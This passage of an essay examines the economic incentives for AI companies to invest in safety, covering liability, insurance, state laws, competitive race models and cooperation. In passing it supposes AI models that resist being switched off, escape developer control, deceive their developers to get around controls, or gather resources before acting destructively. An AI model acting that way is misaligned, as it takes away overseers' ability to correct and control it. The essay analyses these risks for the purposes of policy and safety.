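3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to add, which helps only its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell and compete for customers.

Each company looks ahead when it chooses, so the provider decides on its safety training knowing how that will affect the fees.

An agency's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *N* is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot, including the agency's own training and whatever carries over from the provider's. The cost *a* remains however much training anyone does, *b* is the extra accident cost when training is at its minimum, and β measures how quickly more training reduces that extra cost. Accidents are thus an ordinary running expense, so an agency with a safer chatbot can sell at a lower price.

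This gives competing agencies a reason to spend on safety, because an agency that cuts its accident costs wins some customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but for the agencies as a group, the rivals' losses offset most of it. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than it would if the agencies and the provider were maximising their joint profit.

To illustrate with invented values, suppose there are five agencies, β is 1, and their products score 0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Under Tsoy's formulas, each agency then aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. But adding competitors doesn't always make the market safer. With the same β and similarity score, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's target by about 17%, because each agency sells less and so gains less from cutting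 its costs.

The provider profits from safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model, and it has to bargain for that fee. Suppose it captures half of the gain, charges by subscription, and its training carries over to the agencies' work in proportion to the square root of the amount it does. As long as the agencies are adding training of their own, the provider then does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each bargains alone.

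In that situation the agencies make up the shortfall, so the chatbots are just as safe, but the safety costs more. With enough agencies, the provider may even do so much training that the agencies add none.

This reassurance extends to dangerous AI only if customers could make up that shortfall too. A travel agency can train its chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it has no realistic way to discover whether the underlying model would resist being switched off. Frontier developers are the providers in Tsoy's account, so they would have to find and fix such a fault despite having the weakest incentive to do so.

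Tsoy explicitly leaves catastrophic risks out of the model. Tsoy also assumes that accidents increase in proportion to use, so no single accident ruins everybody, and that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. In this model, splitting existing liability between the provider and the agencies would not change their spending on safety, because the provider would raise its fees to match. Minimum safety standards can raise that spending, though very strict ones might drive the provider out of the market.

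### Scandals that customers forgave

A company may still do well after causing harm that everyone can trace to it. *If Anyone Builds It* points to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and to Boeing, whose managers played down flaws they knew about in the 737 MAX's flight control system. Two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies paid heavily, and both are still giants of their industries. Yudkowsky and Soares think cutting corners helped the companies bring good products to market sooner and more cheaply. An airline that is angry with Boeing has only one other large supplier, which has a long waiting list. Punishing one company deters the next only if the expected penalty is bigger than the gain.

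In July 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, published antisemitic posts and identified itself with Adolf Hitler. The posts were easy to trace because they appeared publicly under Grok's name. Within about a week of the posts, xAI announced a contract with the US Defense Department.

The episode is weaker evidence than it seems. The department gave contracts with the same $200 million ceiling to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that summer, so it did not pick xAI over more careful rivals. Officials had presumably also negotiated most of the terms before the outburst, and they may have expected a military version of Grok to behave differently. Still, xAI did not lose a customer with more reason than most to care about reliability, even after a very public failure to control Grok.

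It is hard to tell from this evidence whether ordinary businesses choose AI suppliers for safety. A company that changes supplier after an incident may also have wanted a lower price or a better model. Business buyers probably consider a model safe if it keeps data private, gets facts right and does not embarrass the firm in front of its customers. A model could do all that and still be dangerous, and buyers can reward only the kinds of safety they can check.

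Banks had an even more direct reason to be careful, since bad loans would ruin them. Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the US Federal Reserve for 18 years, told a congressional committee in October 2008 that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their own shareholders. He said he was in a state of "shocked disbelief". The comparison is imperfect, because banks can hope for a government rescue, which would be impossible after human extinction. But Greenspan also blamed the banks' risk models, whose data generally covered only the previous two decades, a period of euphoria. The banks had judged their investments by their performance in good times, much as a customer might judge an AI system by years of reliable work on small tasks.

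## The case that companies gain from risks whose cost falls on others

Shah, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect the prospect of a loss, whether extinction or a departing customer, to restrain AI companies. Katja Grace argues that people can foresee and dread such a loss and still have good reason to go ahead. In her AI Impacts page on incentives, she concludes that knowing an AI system poses an extinction risk probably won't reliably remove the economic incentive to deploy it. Her argument applies even to people who are neither stupid nor wicked, as long as they gain something from the system and their concern for humanity's survival doesn't vastly outweigh their concern for everything else in their lives.

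### Two people who know the risk

In one of Grace's examples, a customer who needs legal help can pay $10,000 for a human lawyer or $100 for an AI lawyer. The customer believes that the AI has bad motives and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources move to systems like it. They care about this, but one purchase adds very little to the problem, so they use the AI rather than pay $9,900 more for a human.

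Suppose that 100 million such purchases would together cause humanity to lose control over the future, and that each contributes equally. The customer should then hire the human lawyer only if humanity's control is worth at least $990 billion to them (100 million times $9,900). This also counts against the argument that the market punishes unsafe AI, because the customer buys the product knowing that it is dangerous.

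Her other example is closer to a decision at an AI company. Someone has to choose between deploying the largest model so far and trying to call off the project. They believe that models become an existential threat at some size, but they are very unsure what size, and they put the chance that this model is large enough at 1%. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would set their career back by more than that, so they deploy.

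The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that this person values humanity's future at ten careers. Ten may be too low, because a catastrophe that killed them would end their career along with everything else they care about. If they valued humanity's future at 100 careers, the 1% risk would be an expected loss of one career, and they should call off the project.

Grace expects choices like these to be common if advanced AI is dangerous. In many scenarios the disaster comes decades after the decision that led to it. People usually care less about strangers in the future than about benefits to themselves now, and many say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity exists in the long run. Dangerous systems could also be very useful at first. An AI that aggressively maximised coal production might enrich a mining company for years before it had enough resources and control to mine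 coal destructively.

### When the gain outweighs the risk

Grace makes her argument in words, but a simple rule captures it. Let *b* be what the decision-maker gains by going ahead, *p* the chance that going ahead causes a catastrophe, and *L* what the decision-maker would personally lose in one. *L* includes their own death, if they would die, and whatever value they place on other people. Someone who cares only about the average outcome goes ahead if

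*pL* < *b*

At a risk of 1%, the loss has to be more than 100 times the gain to deter them.

Harm to outsiders counts in this rule only as far as the decision-maker cares about it. Suppose a catastrophe would cause the whole world a loss a million times as large as the decision-maker's gain from going ahead, but the loss to the decision-maker would be only 50 times that gain. At a 1% risk, the world's expected loss is 10,000 times the gain, but the decision-maker's is only half the gain, so they go ahead.

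Grace adds that coordination problems weaken the deterrent further. If someone else would cause the same harm anyway with probability *q*, holding back prevents only part of it, and the test becomes

*p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *b*

The table shows how large a loss must be, as a multiple of the gain, to deter someone from taking a risk. If the risk is 1% and there is a 90% chance that someone else would do the same damage, the loss must be more than 1,000 times the gain.

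| Risk from going ahead | Nobody else would cause the harm | 50% chance that someone else would | 90% chance that someone else would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 20 |

Grace and Shah can both be right because they describe different situations. Grace's decision-maker has a system that is probably fine and belongs in the top row, while Shah imagines a developer with overwhelming evidence of danger, who belongs below the bottom row.

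*q* also depends on what other companies decide. If every developer goes ahead because it expects the others to, their expectations could all be correct, yet they could end up worse off than if they had all held back. An agreement that they trusted would bring *q* close to zero and cut the required loss from 1,000 times the gain to 100 times. Competition makes such agreements hard to reach, however.

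Some losses don't shrink when *q* rises. A chief executive dies in an extinction no matter who causes it, but only the company at fault gets sued and disgraced. If *D* is the loss that the decision-maker suffers whoever is to blame, and *R* is the extra loss from being the one to blame, they go ahead if

*p*[(1 − *q*)*D* + *R*] < *b*

When *q* is 90%, a dollar of *R* deters as much as ten dollars of *D*. This is a reason to consider legal measures, since courts and legislatures can increase *R*.

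### How much risk a self-interested person might accept

The rule doesn't specify how much people value their own survival compared with what AI might give them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones used standard economic tools to estimate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. He models a planner who weighs everyone's welfare, so no harm falls on outsiders. But everyone in the model is alike, so the planner would accept roughly as much risk as a typical selfish person who would share in the growth and die in the disaster.

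He starts from the value a typical American places on a year of life, about $250,000, which is roughly six times the $40,000 that person consumes in a year. By this measure, a 1% chance of death is about as bad as losing 6% of consumption for life, or $2,400 a year.

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point the expected loss from the 1% risk equals the gain from 10% growth. How long this takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (log utility), people should use the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer if they survived, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three.

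Small changes to the assumptions give very different answers. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should never switch the AI on. If the annual risk stays at 1% but extra money loses its appeal faster, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

His second model treats adopting the AI as a single gamble and works out the highest chance of extinction that people should accept, so he doesn't have to guess the actual risk. The model assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and a γ of 1 is the log case.

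| | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a γ of exactly 1, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists often use values above 1. With those values, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because money can improve a life only so much. Longer life justifies far more risk. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the chance of dying in a disaster.

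The heads of AI companies should be even less willing than other people to risk death for money, because they already have so much. With γ at 2, an average American should accept a 7.1% risk of death for unlimited consumption. For someone who already consumes 100 times as much, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400. This supports the self-interest argument, since a billionaire who cares mainly about comfort would gain too little from another billion to justify risking death. But if the AI would also halve their chance of dying each year, the same billionaire should accept a risk of about 25%. The formula also leaves out fame and power, which may matter more than money to someone who runs an AI company.

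Life extension also drives the much higher figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier warnings about extinction. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to those 40, the limit is 33%.

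These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also calculates how long people should wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is only about eight months, and the risk at launch would still be nearly 19%. If the risk halves each year, the best wait is 2.6 years, and the risk at launch would be about 3%. Better safety tools can therefore make waiting worthwhile even for someone who cares only about living longer, but the tools have to improve quickly.

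The eight-month wait also becomes 2.6 years if people count each later year of life as worth 3% less than the one before. Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. A healthy, wealthy, middle-aged executive who is motivated by this kind of self-interest should therefore be more patient than most.

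In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. He also says that the models alone do not support any particular policy. He tentatively advises moving quickly until the technology exists, then being ready to slow down before using it fully, because researchers could learn most about its safety at that stage.

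Binder (2021) argues in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish people should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should, though he was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity. He also concludes that spreading safety tools may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a company refuses to launch anything with more than a 20% chance of disaster, and it holds back a new system because the chance is 30%. Then somebody publishes a training method that cuts the risk to 15%, and the company launches. The tool has made the system safer, but the world now faces a 15% risk that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for the time being.

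### Gambling with other people's lives

The models describe what a gamble is worth to the people who take it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks what gives an AI company the right to take that gamble for everyone else. He imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

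Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. A new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but billions of lives are at stake instead of a carful, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of disaster. Altman had also asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking, whereas the driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström thinks these differences all give Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver has.

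Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people name their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström won't name a figure, but he thinks the current risk is well into double digits and far above what he could accept. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

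Doctors need each patient's consent before an operation, but giving every person on Earth a veto would block almost any large project. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He suspects that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

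This argument is about what companies ought to do, and a company could ignore it. But it helps explain why the externality persists. A developer can currently go ahead without the agreement of the people it puts at risk. If it needed their agreement, it would have to offer them something in return or make the system safer.

Häggström believes company leaders are aware of the danger. He notes that in 2023 Dario Amodei put the risk of disaster from AI at 10 to 25%, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, has kept building more capable models. This fits, but doesn't prove, Grace's claim that knowing about a risk doesn't remove the incentive to go ahead. Amodei's estimate was for AI in general, not for any one Anthropic model, and he may believe the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Häggström thinks such beliefs help drive the AI companies, along with commercial incentives, overconfidence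 and the thought that someone else will build the technology anyway.

### Why liability stops at a company's assets

The usual legal remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. If a company had to compensate every victim in full, it would bear the whole cost of the harm, so it would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Regulators would not need to know which precautions those were.

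Liability works only if the company can pay. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when the damages it might owe exceed its assets. A hypothetical company with $20 billion might face a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but courts can't collect more than the company has, so its expected bill is only $200 million. A safety measure that removed the risk for $500 million a year would save society $1.5 billion a year on average, but the company would lose $300 million a year on average by adopting it.

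The company's bill would be the same if the accident did $20 trillion of damage. Liability therefore gives a company no extra reason to prevent the worst disasters, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability also affects companies unequally, since Alphabet has far more to lose in court than a start-up training its first large model on borrowed money.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) identifies several problems in the AI industry besides judgment-proofness. Safety research costs a lot up front, and competitors can use many of the findings, so each company has a reason to do too little of it. An accident at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged the reputation of nuclear power. The company at fault would bear only part of that damage, so AI companies impose risks on one another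 as well as on the public. Trout adds that overconfidence is common in young industries with many start-ups, and an overconfident founder may not worry much about a lawsuit that seems unlikely.

### What compulsory insurance could do

A government could require AI companies to insure themselves for more than they own. Suppose the company with $20 billion has to buy insurance that pays the first $100 billion of any damage. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $1 billion a year. The company still expects to lose another $200 million a year of its own money, because the accident would cost more than the insurance covers. The $500 million safety measure would now save it $1.2 billion a year, so it has a good reason to adopt the measure. The company has to pay the premium every year, whether or not its managers believe an accident will happen.

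All this assumes that the insurer can tell whether the safety measure works. If it can't, it will charge $1 billion either way, and the company will again save only $200 million by removing the risk. Insurance can even make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If this company were insured, it would pay nothing for a $15 billion accident that it would otherwise have to pay for in full.

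Insurers can limit moral hazard by making customers pay part of each claim, charging careless customers more, inspecting what customers do, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules. Some also fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. Trout calls it a "net regulatory effect" when these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

Insurers have spread good safety practices in some industries, but in others they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information to avoid liability. Trout thinks insurance is most useful for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because the market gives companies little reason to prevent those.

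Trout does not expect suitable AI insurance to appear by itself, and proposes a narrow legal requirement to carry it. The requirement would apply only to a few major developers, and only to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. If OpenAI and Google jointly owned their insurer, each would lose money when the other had an accident, so each would want the other to be careful. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because it would then be paying premiums to itself.

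Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and may gain if insurance becomes compulsory, although the company did not fund the research. The proposal shares some of liability's limits. Every policy has a maximum payout, so harm beyond it would still fall on the public, and no insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction. An insurer that relied on the developer's own tests would overlook any danger those tests missed. Insurance is most likely to help with disasters that are too big for one company to pay for, small enough for an insurer to survive, and caused by faults an inspector could find.

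### What state laws require

American states have mostly chosen disclosure over compulsory insurance. California passed the first of three similar laws in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a very large model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition includes incidents where a model escapes its developer's control, so it covers threatening AI as well as misuse.

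California gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", a term that leaves out many warning signs. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it outside a test to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so California might not have required a report of a similar incident. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that legislators narrowed the definitions of some kinds of incident to require actual harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

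The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It uses the same revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles each risk. California requires only a description of the company's approach, so a company that must keep its commitments may prefer to make them vague.

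Illinois went further with SB 315, the first American law to make large AI developers hire outside auditors every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, and the auditors must have relevant expertise and no financial conflict of interest (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes them as audits of whether a company complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks. A company with a weak framework might therefore pass even if its model is dangerous.

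The fines are too small to shift much of the cost back to the company. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original law allowed $10 million and $30 million. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is under 11 minutes' worth.

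Delay could easily cost more than the fine. The smallest covered company would lose about $4 million if postponing a model for a month cut that month's revenue by a tenth. A manager who thought only about money would break the rules and pay the $1 million fine, even if the state was certain to find out.

But the fines are for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework, and aren't meant to match the damage from a catastrophe. They also may not be the main reason to comply. A company could lose far more if customers and investors learned that it had lied about safety. Its published promises might also help victims show in court that it had been careless. New York's law doesn't let private citizens sue over violations of it, but someone injured by an AI system could still sue under existing law. The damages could far exceed $3 million, limited by what the company could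 pay.

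## The case that competition pushes careful companies into risk

Fines, lawsuits and insurance change what a company loses by causing harm, but competition adds the risk that a less careful rival will overtake it if it is careful.

In June 2025 Elon Musk said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real, but then decided that it was happening with or without him: "you can either be a spectator or a participant. I'd rather be a participant." This is Grace's "someone else will do it" calculation, but by joining, Musk also gave every other company another competitor to worry about. Yudkowsky and Soares, who quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, think such reasoning is only part of why companies build AI they consider dangerous.

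### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a four-step model to work out how much safety competing teams would give up if the first advanced AI were extremely powerful.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and only that AI matters.
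4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team in the race as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If μ is 10, dropping them helps only a tenth as much.

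Suppose two teams have μ and enmity both set to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each has an even chance of winning and is certain to succeed if it wins, so each has an expected value of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value rises to about 0.54, even though its AI now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The other team has the same reason to cut its own safety.

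The teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team then expects 0.25, and a team that cut further to 0.4 would expect only 0.24. Neither team has gained ground on the other, and each expects half of what it would have had if both had stayed safe.

The general formula comes from the same trade-off. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, so the cost is ε/*n*. The two balance when

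*s* = μ/(*en*)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

### Rivals, enmity and knowledge

In this formula, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. A team's own precautions are then less likely to matter, but cutting them helps the team just as much as before. In the example above, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. A company that joins because it expects the race to happen anyway can therefore make it more dangerous, even if the company is no more reckless than the others.

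Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases in which the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *c*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1. The chance of disaster is then

- 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*) if μ is less than *K*
- *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to take enough risk to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by going just below 0.2, and would prefer that small chance of success to losing. The leader is secure only at 0.3, where the runner-up would have to abandon safety entirely to win. In general, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead. The chance of disaster is

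- 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is less than *e*
- 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
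| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows nothing has to assume it is average, but a team that knows it is weak also knows that it will probably lose unless it cuts corners on safety. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts corners even if both are very capable. This makes public knowledge the most dangerous case in the bottom row, where capability matters more.

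Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win safely.

These percentages aren't estimates of the real risk, because nobody has measured μ or enmity for AI companies. The model is more useful for showing which changes would reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research where teams gain little by cutting corners on safety.

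### If nobody wins outright

Rohin Shah, who expects power to shift gradually, rejects the assumption of a single winner. He also told AI Impacts that he didn't think people would race ahead with no thought for safety just to win. In the model, they ignore safety when μ is close to zero, because even a tiny cut in safety then decides who gets everything.

In the model, a smaller prize means lower enmity. Suppose the leader would end up with 55% of the benefits from AI and the runner-up with 45%. A rival's success is then worth 45/55 as much to a team as its own, so enmity is about 0.18. With two teams and μ at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero if neither team knows any capabilities, and from 67% to 17% if both know them all. Shah's view that extinction is far worse than losing also implies lower enmity, because it makes a rival's success much better than a disaster.

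If each team knows only its own capability, however, the risk falls only to 44%. The risk-taking starts with the weakest teams, which almost never win and so have almost nothing to lose. A slightly stronger team that stayed safe would lose to one of these weaker, more dangerous teams, so it cuts its own safety to stay ahead. Teams stronger than that one then do the same for the same reason. A company can end up taking risks this way even if it hardly cares about winning.

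A race without a finish line also lasts longer. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah's colleague compares it to the cold war, when each side kept building nuclear weapons because it feared the other would destroy the ones it had. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a perpetual race. They expect companies in one to keep hurrying, especially when they are close together, while a company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. They also admit that being first may not be worth much, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its customers. Some studies find that this often outweighs the advantages of going first.

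Another assumption is that more safety always slows a team down. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for the kinds of safety that customers notice, since a chatbot that ignores instructions is hard to sell. But safety that doesn't slow teams down helps only if it exceeds the level they would choose under competition anyway. In the two-team example, that level is 0.5. If the first 0.4 of safety didn't slow the teams down, they would still settle at 0.5. If the first 0.8 didn't, they would settle at 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 20%.

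The model may also understate the risk. It values a disaster at 0 for everyone, including the team that caused it, which is right for extinction but not for a catastrophe that falls mostly on outsiders. If the winner kept a fifth of the prize even after a disaster, the two teams would settle at a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster would rise to 75%. If the winner kept a third, neither team would take any precautions.

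Finally, each team in the model chooses its safety level once, and the model has no warning signs that could prompt a team to raise it. Real companies can become more careful as they see more evidence of danger, and Shah's optimism depends on them doing so.

### When companies can cooperate on safety

All the teams in the race would be better off if they could agree to be careful. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, asked what would make such an agreement hold. They use "cooperation" to mean that each company maintains an acceptable level of safety, expecting the others to do the same. The companies would still compete on everything else.

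A company's decision depends on five things: the chance *p* that its rival will be careful, and its own payoff in each of four outcomes. Call the payoff *a* if both are careful, *b* if only this company is, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. The company should be careful if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Suppose *a* is 100, *b* is 40, *c* is 110 and *d* is 60. The company then does better by cutting corners even if it is certain its rival will be careful. Suppose a regulator then imposes a penalty worth 15 on any company that cuts corners, which lowers *c* to 95 and *d* to 45. The company now does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If a careful company lost less when its rival cut corners, so that *b* was 43, a 29% chance would be enough.

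A policy may therefore only have to lower the required trust to a level that companies already have, rather than make caution in their interest in every case. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about AI development, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. They also want companies to collaborate on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those that meet safety standards.

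Both trust and distrust can be self-reinforcing, because companies have more reason to keep their promises when rivals show they are keeping theirs, and more reason to cheat when rivals seem to be cheating. Openness about safety therefore helps, although Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities can do harm. A company could in principle show its rivals how it tests a model without revealing how capable the model is, but detailed test results would often reveal both.

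Companies that deal with each other repeatedly find it easier to cooperate, because they can punish cheating in later dealings. Very fast progress would weaken this threat, since the companies might not deal with each other again. Companies may also disagree about what they promised or cut corners without realising it, and the formula doesn't account for either problem.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early to market, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is the one Narayanan and Kapoor give for other industries, that these companies already bear the cost of unsafe products. In 2019, AI companies faced much weaker rules than drug companies did.

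### What competition law allows

Companies that agree with each other to be careful may break the law. American antitrust law forbids agreements "in restraint of trade" because competitors have often used them to keep prices high. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examined what antitrust law would let frontier developers do.

Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output as automatically illegal, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research would probably pass that test. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. But two companies could get into legal trouble if they agreed to pay for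 safety research by setting a minimum price for their safest models, or if they told each other their release dates.

An agreement to pause is much riskier because a pause limits output. Felstead considers a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. Its legality depends on how the companies arrange it:

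- If each company decides independently to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court could condemn it automatically.
- If each company signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to stop when anyone's model fails, the arrangement may still count as a joint limit on output. Objective tests and an independent auditor would give the companies a better defence.
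- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it don't violate competition law.

When Amodei and Altman called for slower progress in September 2026, each could therefore have slowed their own company with little legal risk, but a contract between them to slow down together would have been legally riskier.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal might be an illegal agreement to limit output.

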